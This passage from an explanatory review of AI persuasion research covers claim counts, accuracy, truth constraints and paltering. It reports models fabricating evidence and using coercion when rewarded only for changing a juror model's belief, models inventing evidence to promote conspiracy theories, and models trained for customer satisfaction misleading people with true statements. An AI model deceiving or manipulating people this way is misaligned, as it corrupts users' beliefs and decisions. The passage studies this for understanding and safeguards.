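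Two other explanations, length and confident language, had less support. When the same analysis included both the number of words and the number of claims, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This is evidence against length alone as the explanation, although words and claims rise together so closely that no analysis can separate them completely. AI hedged less than people did, but it also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for this kind of language didn't reduce its persuasive advantage.

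### Why more claims might persuade more

The simplest explanation is that each claim shifts the person's attitude a little. In the weighted sum, a claim about the police plan makes the rally look safer, and a claim about past rallies makes it look safer still. Later claims would add less because they repeat earlier ones or concern things the person cares less about. This explanation can also account for the norms prompt, since claims that don't bear on whether a policy is good would add little.

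Alternatively, most claims may do nothing, and a long list just improves the odds of including one that matters to this particular person. If each claim has a chance p of being that one, then the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, at least one succeeds 46% of the time with 12 claims and 85% of the time with 37. If having at least one succeed moves someone 11 points, the average effects differ by about 4.3 points, almost exactly how much the AI's effect fell when the researchers slowed it down. It was easy to choose the 5% and the 11 points to fit this result, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible.

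In the earlier experiments, giving the model personal information beforehand increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. If persuasion were mostly a search for the right claim, this information should have helped more. Perhaps people's age, party and stated reasons reveal little about which fact will move them, or perhaps the model gets the information it needs during the conversation.

A third possibility is that people hardly weigh the claims and instead take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found evidence for this in 1984. Students read either three or nine arguments for a university proposal, and the arguments were either all strong or all weak. Students the proposal would not affect were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Students it would affect were more persuaded by nine only when the arguments were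 strong.

Like the first group, many people in a paid online study have little at stake in the policy and no particular reason to think hard about it. But if they were responding only to the number of factual claims, Grok-3 should have been the most persuasive model, and the norms prompt should have persuaded more than the basic one.

The last explanation concerns speed. Someone who receives six claims in a single 300-word message can't object to all of them, so she may answer one and let the others stand. A debater who sends one claim every minute and a half gives her time to think of a counterexample. On this account, the AI persuades her partly by making claims faster than she can answer them, rather than by teaching her something.

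Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effects kept at least as large a share of their initial size as those of human persuaders. This makes the AI's effects harder to explain as opinions formed without much thought.

The data don't show which of these explanations is right, and more than one could be. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. People who know less have more to learn from each claim, but they are also less able to object and more likely to be impressed by a long list.

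Separating the effects of claim count, reply length and delay would take an experiment that varies each independently. Some 300-word replies could contain ten claims, and others two claims plus explanation. Short and long replies could each arrive either at once or after a minute and a half. If replies with ten claims changed attitudes more than replies with two at the same length and delay, the number of claims would have an effect of its own. Adding true but irrelevant claims would then show whether people were weighing the claims or just responding to how many there were.

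## Why more persuasive models tend to make more false claims

Most of the factual claims chatbots made in these experiments were true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the cut-off for counting a claim as accurate.

The prompts, models and training methods that made conversations more persuasive usually lowered the percentage of claims that were accurate. Perhaps false claims are especially persuasive, or perhaps models make mistakes more often when they produce more factual claims. The evidence favours the second explanation, although false claims may still account for some of the persuasion.

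### How far accuracy fell

With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% when it had other prompts. Accuracy fell for all four models in the third experiment:

| Model | Accurate, other prompts | Accurate, information prompt | True claims, information prompt | False claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90% | 84% | 9.2 | 1.7 |
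| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% | 17.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% | 15.8 | 19.4 |

The last two columns show each model's average number of claims multiplied by the share that were accurate and the share that were inaccurate, respectively. These figures are approximate because the researchers averaged the shares over conversations, so a conversation with two claims counted as much as one with forty.

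Training had similar effects. The update that made GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. Reward modelling, which made the open models more persuasive, lowered theirs by 2.2 points.

The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive averaged 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, so about 6.8 were false and 15.8 true. (In the July 2025 preprint, the figures were 22.1 claims and 29.7%, or about 6.6 false and 15.5 true.) The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, so about 0.9 were false and 4.7 true.

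The most persuasive conversations contained over three times as many true claims as usual, and over seven times as many false ones. At average accuracy, 3.6 of the 22.5 claims would have been false. So roughly half of the increase in false claims came from making more claims, and the rest from lower accuracy.

These models are now old, and the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. Scores also varied between experiments (GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second and 81% in the third), so only comparisons within an experiment mean much.

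The experiments with debaters used newer models, all given the information prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues report that accuracy still varied widely, with some models more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. An information prompt evidently doesn't make every model less accurate than a person arguing the same case.

### Persuasion without the loss of accuracy

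Training open models to imitate especially persuasive conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, while their persuasiveness stayed about the same. One likely reason is that many of the conversations came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the open models.

Among the open models that received the same conversational training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised the share of accurate claims by 5.0 percentage points (interval 2.3 to 7.8). About 40% of the smallest model's claims were accurate, compared with 74% of the largest model's.

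A model can also become both less persuasive and less accurate. In the Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that telling models to avoid facts lowered their accuracy ratings by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale and reduced their persuasive effect by more than half. A model that doesn't use evidence can still make vague assertions, and some of those will be wrong.

These results suggest that a given gain in persuasiveness does not always come with the same loss of accuracy. The trade-off appeared when researchers pushed a given model to produce more facts or selected its replies for persuasiveness, but not when they made the model more capable or gave it better examples to copy.

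### Whether false claims do the persuading

False claims could in principle persuade better than true ones, because a model can invent exactly the evidence it needs. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but persuasion did not increase (the estimated change was −0.7 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 0.3).

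The researchers take this as evidence that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. This evidence is rather weak, because the instruction barely changed what the model did. Conversations with the information prompt averaged about nine claims in that experiment, so a rise of 2.5 percentage points is roughly one extra false claim in every four conversations. Even if a false claim were as persuasive as any other, the effect on persuasion would have been far too small to detect.

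The researchers also compared all their conditions, asking whether those with more false claims were more persuasive once they had adjusted for the total number of claims. In the third experiment, the fitted relationship was:

attitude change = constant + 0.31 × all claims − 0.30 × false claims

It is easy to misread the −0.30. Holding the total constant means that each extra false claim replaces a true one, so a coefficient of zero would mean that the two persuade equally well. Splitting the total into true and false claims makes this clearer:

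attitude change = constant + 0.31 × true claims + 0.01 × false claims

On this estimate, a true claim is associated with about 0.3 points of attitude change and a false one with almost none. The researchers ran the same analysis on the other three sets of conversations and never found that replacing true claims with false ones was associated with more persuasion. In one set, which included very small models that made many mistakes and were also unpersuasive, it was associated with significantly less. In the other two, the results are compatible with no difference.

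The table above shows much the same thing. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were equally persuasive and made similar numbers of true claims, although GPT-4o made about four more false ones. Grok-3 made a similar number of true claims and about 19 false ones, but was the least persuasive of the three.

However, in the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which suggests that false claims also contribute to it. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If false claims had no effect, leaving them out should have improved the prediction.

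Grok-3 may explain part of the disagreement. If it persuaded poorly for some other reason, such as its style, its false claims would look like the cause in an analysis of only four models. But thirteen groups is also a small sample, and the researchers did not randomly assign how many claims were false in either analysis.

The two results still put rough limits on how much false claims could matter. If each false claim is as persuasive as a true one, at 0.30 points, the 6.8 false claims in the most persuasive conversations account for about 2 of the 15.9 points of attitude change. If false claims have no effect, they account for none. Either way, most of the effect came from something else, and nothing suggests that a model needs false claims to be persuasive. Giving a model a truth constraint tests this more directly.

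### Why audiences don't correct the problem

In the debater experiments, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found that the correlation between this rating and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05, which means the two have about a quarter of one percent of their variation in common. Inaccurate models would lose influence if people noticed false claims and held them against the persuader, but the weak correlation suggests that participants mostly didn't notice them.

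The question was about lying, and people may notice an error without thinking that anyone lied. But people also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In the earlier experiments, for example, participants who talked to Grok-3 with the information prompt gave an average of 75 out of 100 when asked whether they had learned a lot, and those who talked to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the same prompt gave 72. More than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate, compared with about one in six of GPT-4o's.

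The unrestricted AI in the debater experiments made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, too many for anyone to look up in that time. Few people know enough about a randomly assigned policy to spot a wrong figure. Lindgren and colleagues found that people's judgements about whether a statistic is true also depend on its wording and whether it suits their views.

In ordinary life, people have more time to check claims, and an opponent or a journalist may check for them. But they might also check less, because nobody else can object when they talk to a chatbot about politics in private.

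### Accuracy on the left and right

Accuracy can also depend on which side the model argues for. In all three election experiments by Lin and colleagues, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made less accurate statements than models arguing for the opponent. The gap was largest in the United States, where the pro-Trump model's accuracy ratings were 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris model's on a 100-point scale. With the usual instructions, the gap was about 6 points in Poland and 2 in Canada.

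The American gap was largest at the start of the conversation. Assuming equal groups, the researchers' fitted statistical model implies a gap of about 35 points in the first message and 9 in the fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump AI model became more accurate as the conversation went on.

The researchers also gave 12 other models the opening text from 400 of the American participants and checked their first replies. Every model was less accurate when arguing for Trump, by an average of 49 points.

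The pro-Trump model was less accurate than the pro-Harris model, but this did not seem to make it more persuasive. It raised the share of participants who said they would vote for its candidate by 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 points for the pro-Harris model. The intervals overlap, so the two may have been equally effective.

A politically biased fact-checker could produce a gap like this, so the researchers tested theirs, an AI model from the search company Perplexity. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated less with one another (0.62). The researchers also showed 80 of its assessments to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and the group's average response to each one was to agree.

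The agreement is weaker evidence of the AI's accuracy than it seems, because the group judged the AI's assessments instead of rating the statements directly. Reading the AI's reasons for a verdict may have persuaded people to agree with it.

The ratings also mixed inaccuracy with one-sidedness. A message crediting Trump's tax reforms with economic growth scored 25, partly because the AI fact-checker rated its selection of facts as biased. A pro-Trump message about a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains scored 95, although the AI labeled it biased too. If the fact-checker penalized slanted selection in some messages but not in others, part of the gap may reflect paltering or inconsistent scoring rather than false claims.

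It is unclear why the gap exists. The models may have learned from text in which people defending these candidates made more false claims. Or the gap may be specific to these candidates, since three elections are too few to separate a candidate's politics from everything else about them. When models argued for or against legalizing psychedelics in Massachusetts, their accuracy did not depend on which side they took.

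### Possible reasons for the trade-off

None of these experiments establishes why pushing a model to persuade makes it less accurate, though several hypotheses are plausible.

#### Running out of familiar facts

A model may know a limited number of facts about a policy reliably. If it has to keep producing evidence, it moves on to obscure studies and figures it recalls less accurately, so it makes more mistakes. The information prompt makes this more likely by asking for facts that the user is unlikely to know.

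The true claims in the table fit this idea fairly well. With the information prompt, the three models that made the most claims each made about 16 or 17 true ones, whether their total was 22 or 35, so almost all the extra claims were false.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Without the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made slightly fewer claims than the August 2024 version made with it, yet its claims were less accurate (78% versus 84%). OpenAI's update must have changed something besides the number of claims.

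Accuracy should also decline over a conversation as a model uses up its best material. In the American election experiment, however, accuracy rose by about 6 points with each message. That system included a Perplexity model as well as GPT-4o, and if it could search the web for new facts, it would have been less likely to run out.

#### Training that rewards only agreement

When researchers or companies train a model on whether people agree with it or like its replies, a false claim earns the same reward as a true one if people don't notice it is false. The reward model in the earlier experiments, for example, did not factor in whether a reply was true. Something similar might explain the GPT-4o update if part of its training rewarded replies that users liked, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to tell.

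Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using criminal cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence it cited that wasn't on the list was fabricated.

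The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how much the juror's estimated probability of conviction rose:

reward = final probability − initial probability + a small bonus for correct formatting

With a juror who started at 10%, the smallest prosecutor model initially raised the probability by 49 percentage points, and by 86 after 100 rounds of training. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they were not trained to do.

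Nobody told the models to lie, but the reward did not distinguish between fabrication and logical argument. Both were among the strategies most closely associated with persuading the juror.

This is good evidence that rewarding belief change alone can produce false claims. It's weaker evidence about persuading people, because the juror was also a model. The prosecutors learned to use lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which probably wouldn't persuade a human jury.

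#### Losing track of what is true

The models may not have recognized some of their fabrications as false. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models claims that the prosecutors had made up and asked whether they were true facts about the case. Models with more training accepted more of the same fabrications as true. They also made more errors when asked in the middle of the argument than when asked separately. Arguing for a side may therefore make a model worse at telling evidence from fabrication, which could help explain why accuracy falls even when nobody trains the model to persuade.

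Training the prosecutors to recognize fabrications did not solve the problem, however. They became almost perfect at it but used about as many dishonest and coercive strategies as before.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted a penalty for each dishonest or coercive strategy the prosecutor used, which cut the number of such strategies by more than half. The models still became about a quarter more persuasive than they were at the start, though training without the penalty had improved them much more. Most of the reduction was in coercion, and false or misleading claims were harder to train away.

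#### Claims that are hard to check

Fact-checking errors might account for part of the measured fall in accuracy. An AI fact-checker may give a true but obscure claim a low score because it finds no support for it online. A prompt that asks for unfamiliar facts would then appear to reduce accuracy more than it does.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between their AI's ratings and those of two professional fact-checkers. But all 198 messages the fact-checkers rated came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made far fewer claims than the later models. A professional check of a sample of messages from Grok-3 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, both given the information prompt, would show how much of the measured fall in accuracy was real.

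## What happens when a persuasive model must stay truthful

Telling a persuasive model not to make false claims is the most direct way to find out how much it depends on them. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot this instruction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about 60%, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed.

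That is the best evidence so far that accuracy can work as a safeguard. But the chatbot still persuaded some people of false theories, mostly by making true statements.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues ran four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A fact-checking model later rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

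Participants then talked to a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. Undecided people are useful here because their ratings can move in either direction. Comparing believers with sceptics would make it hard to separate the effect of the argument's direction from the effect of who was hearing it.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The third study also used standard GPT-4o, but its prompt included a truth constraint, an instruction to always use accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion.

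| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o with truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

These changes are measured from before the conversation to after it, without a control group. The researchers left one out because earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about something else.

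Without the truth constraint, the model was about equally persuasive arguing for the theory and against it, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. When prompted to promote the theory, standard GPT-4o tried to do so in 97% of conversations.

The averages were equal, but in the first study 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of people who heard the case for it. Arguments against a theory led some people to drop it almost entirely, while arguments for it more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

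People didn't seem to mind being misled, presumably because they didn't notice. In the first two studies, they rated the model promoting the theory as making stronger arguments than the model opposing it, and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before. This preference may not be reliable, because when the researchers pooled all four studies and kept only the conversations where the model followed its instructions, the ratings were higher for the model opposing the theory.

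### Why promotion became weaker

The truth constraint weakened promotion in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. It often started by presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other 85.2%, it argued for the theory, but its effect was only 64% of standard GPT-4o's.

The overall result is an average of the two groups, which gives a rough figure for the conversations where the model complied:

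4.6 = 0.852 × effect when complying + 0.148 × (−14.4)

When the model complied, the effect works out to about 7.9 points. Of the 7.3-point fall from 11.9 to 4.6, about 4.0 points came from weaker persuasion when the model complied and 3.3 from conversations where it didn't. Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to noncompliance, but by these figures noncompliance accounts for slightly less than half of it.

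The split matters because a more obedient model might never change sides. It would then keep about two thirds of its power to promote false theories while following the truth constraint.

It's less clear why the model was weaker when it complied. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with or without the constraint, but false claims fell from roughly three to fewer than one. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, swapping two false claims for true ones would have made almost no difference. Perhaps false claims are more persuasive in arguments for a conspiracy theory, where a single invented document can seem to prove the case. Or the instruction may have made the model argue more cautiously.

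The comparison between the second and third studies also has weaknesses. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the people in the third study were about eleven years younger on average. They also didn't preregister the third study, so they label all its results exploratory.

Because the third study used random assignment, it is safer to conclude that promotion was much weaker than debunking under a truth constraint. But when the researchers looked only at conversations where the model complied, and matched them with comparable conversations arguing against a theory, the gap shrank to 3.1 points (interval 0.1 to 6.1), which is barely distinguishable from zero.

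### Models that decline without being told

In the fourth study, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that were then among the most advanced. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the models themselves.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when promoting | Change in belief when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
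| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. People who talked to the model believed the theory less afterward.

GPT-5.2 showed this restraint by default, while GPT-4o showed it only occasionally, and only with a truth constraint. The other three models were just as advanced but mostly complied with the request, so restraint doesn't come automatically with capability. It also protects only the people who talk to GPT-5.2, since anyone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory could have used one of the other three.

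Among the three models that complied, there is no sign that those that lied more were more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief by 7 points more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

All three were more persuasive than GPT-4o, and the models in this study also wrote about twice as much per conversation (an average of 2,580 words, versus 1,250). That fits the debater experiments, where an AI was no longer more persuasive than people once the researchers limited the length and speed of its responses.

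### Correcting the deception

Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a theory got a correction before leaving. They first read a notice that the AI may have used false or fabricated information. Then they talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim.

In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving people 3.2 points below where they had started. One participant's belief in the theory about aircraft rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

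The fourth study is evidence against the idea that people were simply giving way to whichever AI spoke last. In that study, people who had heard the case against their theory also received the correction, and their belief in it stayed low.

But these were ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, from a model that had access to exactly what the first one had said, and after the researchers had admitted the deception. Someone who hears the same false claims from a chatbot at home isn't told about the deception. The correction also worked by rebutting false claims, so it isn't obvious what it would rebut after a conversation that contained none.

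### Misleading with true statements

Even when GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories without a truth constraint, most of what it said was accurate. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of these conversations rated most accurate. In the first three studies, those conversations raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points, compared with 13.6, 11.9 and 4.6 for all conversations arguing for a theory.

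Each of these groups had only about 100 people. The researchers also didn't assign accuracy at random, so theories with more true evidence behind them probably led to more accurate conversations. Still, the model was nearly as persuasive when its accuracy was high.

Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which passively leaves out relevant information.

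Suppose a council member asks an official whether the last rally was peaceful. The official knows that police left before the fighting began, but answers only that they made no arrests. He has said nothing false, but she now believes the rally was peaceful. In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers says that this tactic, called paltering, has the same effect as lying but lets the speaker feel less deceptive.

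For a person, paltering means knowingly leading someone to a false conclusion. It is hard to establish whether a language model does this knowingly, but the listener ends up with the same false belief either way.

Costello and colleagues also distinguish an argument's local truth, which is whether each claim is true, from its global truth, which is whether the conclusion is true. An argument for the theory about aircraft could use only true claims and still reach a false conclusion. In the 1950s, the US Army sprayed a chemical tracer over American cities, and governments do seed clouds to make rain. A fact-checker would pass both claims, but neither shows that the white trails behind airliners are anything other than condensation.

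A model can still mislead people when its sources check out. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways language models deceive, includes selective citation of real sources and accurate quotes taken out of context.

### Ten true facts

We can use the weighted sum to see what happens when a model reports only some of the facts. Suppose there are ten equally important facts about whether to allow the rally. Five favour allowing it (+1 each) and five count against it (−1 each). A council member who knows all ten gives each a weight of 0.1, so her attitude is 0.

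Now suppose she knows nothing about the rally and asks a chatbot, which tells her only the five favourable facts. The weights of the facts she knows must add up to 1, so each of the five gets 0.2, and her attitude is +1.

| What the council member has to go on | Accuracy of what the model said | Total weight, favourable facts | Total weight, unfavourable facts | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten facts, equally stressed | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
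| All ten facts, favourable ones stressed | 100% | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Five favourable facts, plus three unfavourable ones she already knew | 100% | 0.625 | 0.375 | +0.25 |
| Five favourable facts only | 100% | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Emphasis framing stresses the favourable facts, which produces the second row. If the unfavourable facts are left out altogether, all the weight moves to one side, as in the last row. So selecting facts is the extreme case of emphasis framing, in which the facts shift the weight as a headline or slogan normally would.

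The council member feels informed because she has learned five facts. Only someone who knows the other five can see the framing. The accuracy score is the same in every row, so it can't be used to distinguish a fair summary from a completely one-sided one.

The third row shows that the model's choice of facts sways a person much less if she already knows three of the facts it left out. If she knows only that the model is arguing for one side, she can guess that it left something out, but not what.

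In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) ran an experiment much like this example, but without AI. They asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Each of the other groups read the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

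Among people who read everything, 55% recommended merging. Reading only the arguments for merging raised this by 33 percentage points, to about 88%. Reading only the arguments against it lowered it by 32 points, to about 23%. The 65-point gap between these two one-sided groups is larger than the gap in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

People who read only one side, with no indication that half the material was missing, felt just as well informed as people who read both. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65).

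Some participants then read the other side's arguments. About two thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough switched that the overall share in favour of merging returned to roughly that of the group that had read both sides' arguments from the start. Supplying the missing facts therefore works as a correction, provided someone knows which facts are missing.

The school was fictional, so nobody had an opinion or any knowledge of the case beforehand. The effect would presumably be smaller on a familiar issue, since most people there would be in the third row of the example's table rather than the last.

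### How AI systems select and arrange facts

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's selection of information affects attitudes when the available information stays the same. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some people also saw a 100-word GPT-4o summary that drew only on those results but stressed either the benefits or the harms.

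The summaries moved attitudes by about 0.4 points in either direction on a six-point scale, equivalent to 7 to 8 points on a 0-to-100 scale. That is close to the 9.4 points from an average conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although the issues and scales differ too much for a direct comparison. The summaries also provide a comparison that experiments on persuasion prompts lacked, because they added emphasis but no new facts.

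The summary added no facts to the page. But people spent no more time on pages with a summary than on pages without one, despite the extra text, so some may have read the summary instead of the results. For them, the summary left facts out rather than just stressing others. Some of the material was also false, so the study tested selection, not truthful persuasion.

GPT-4o wrote one-sided summaries because the researchers asked for them. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested whether models slant a summary when given only an ordinary institutional goal, such as getting more families to enrol in a health plan. They gave 12 model versions, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, three favourable and three unfavourable facts about each of 160 decisions, all of them true. Each model wrote one summary with the goal and one without.

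The models almost never left a fact out. Their summaries included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts when the models had a goal, compared with 99.6% when they didn't. But having a goal changed the order and wording of the facts. The favourable fact in a pair came first about 11 percentage points more often, and every model used language that favoured the goal more. In one case, a maximum annual cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900".

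That counts against the idea that models readily hide facts when promoting something. But these models had a list of six facts to summarize. In a conversation about a rally, a model has no such list and can't mention everything it knows, so it has to choose which facts to include.

Models can write more balanced text on request. When Giannouris and colleagues told two of the smaller models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any of them, the slant in wording fell by almost two thirds. The researchers didn't measure whether this changed readers' decisions.

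Training can instead encourage paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small models that helped people shop. The model had access to a product's features, but the customer could see only its price. Training the models for customer satisfaction made paltering more common and more harmful. Before training, a paltering reply reduced the value of the customer's choice about as much as an unsupported claim did. After training, the harm from paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language measured.

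The same training also made outright false claims far more common, so the models didn't switch from lying to paltering. The models were small and are now old, and another AI judged which replies counted as paltering. People who labelled examples of misleading language for the study agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, which suggests even careful readers have trouble recognizing it.

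### Accurate stories and election answers

The largest test of accurate but misleading content comes from Facebook. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines. Some links led to false stories that fact-checkers had flagged. Others led to unflagged stories that could still discourage vaccination, such as an accurate *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. A reader could easily conclude from the report that the vaccine killed him, or that such deaths were common.

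According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, the flagged stories had 46 times less impact than the unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that the unflagged stories were less persuasive to each person who saw them, but that far more people saw them. The total is a simple product:

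total effect = effect per view × number of views

For example, if flagged stories had twice the effect per view, the unflagged ones would need 92 times as many views to do 46 times the damage.

This shows how much material can remain after fact-checkers have done their job, and a chatbot that stuck to true claims could produce that kind of material for every user who asked. False stories may still be harmful, since so few people saw them partly because fact-checkers had caught them. Stories that weren't flagged may also have been inaccurate.

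Evidence on what chatbots tell voters is much harder to interpret. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* describes a Forum AI review of more than 12,500 answers from four leading chatbots, which found that 90% of answers about the midterms had a material flaw. One of Forum AI's experts wrote the article.

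The 90% figure combines factual errors, partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets. It counts an answer with a wrong polling date the same as an accurate answer that relies on one side's sources, but a truth constraint would address only the first. Without separate figures, we can't tell how much of the problem would remain if the chatbots made no factual errors.

### How far accuracy can protect people

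The case for making accuracy the main safeguard against manipulation has four steps:

1. Models persuade mainly by making factual claims.
2. People can't tell which of the claims are false, so the protection has to come from the model.
3. Developers can get models to make only true claims.
4. A model that makes only true claims can't convince people of much that is false.

The evidence for the first step is good but incomplete. Models told to lead with facts persuade best, though prompts that produced few claims still kept most of the persuasive effect. The second step is well supported, because people's ratings of whether their partner had lied were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

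The third holds only if developers want it to. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut GPT-4o's false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%, and GPT-5.2 didn't need it. But whoever writes the prompt can leave that sentence out, and three of the four advanced models invented evidence when the prompt allowed it.

Truthfulness standards also require someone to decide what is true. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for such standards, warns that political interests could capture whatever body decides. It therefore recommends rules that aim to prevent egregious untruths rather than force AI systems to agree. Such rules would still allow paltering, which misleads people using only true statements.

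How badly omission breaks the fourth step depends on the subject. For most conspiracy theories, nearly all the relevant facts count against the theory. A model that has to argue for one truthfully soon runs short of facts to use, which may be why GPT-4o sometimes ended up arguing against it instead. Truth constraints have so far been tested mainly on questions like these, where they should work best.

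In the rally example, each side has five good facts, so a truth constraint doesn't limit either side. A model could move the council member from 0 to +1 without making a false claim. Allowing the rally is a reasonable position, so there may be no false conclusion to detect either. The problem is that she would have been undecided if she had heard the other facts.

An obvious remedy, requiring models to include the important facts on both sides, depends on someone deciding which facts are important. People disagree about that even when they agree on the facts. For instance, Fox News reported a complaint from the Media Research Center, a conservative group, about three chatbots that largely ignored a controversy over a Democratic candidate's old Reddit posts when asked for the latest major developments involving him. Whether the omission was misleading or reasonable in a short answer depends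 on how much the posts should matter to a voter, which fact-checking can't settle.

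## Effects on actions, over time and in everyday chatbot use

Most AI persuasion experiments ask people for their opinion a few minutes after the conversation. Campaigns want signatures, donations and votes, often weeks later, from people who aren't paid to listen.

Attitude results are a poor guide to how people act, how long the effects last, and how much chatbots persuade in everyday use. Telling a model to give facts about an issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the worst of eight ways to get people to sign a petition. Most of the attitude change faded within months. When researchers had a chatbot argue covertly during everyday use, opinions barely changed.

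### Signing petitions

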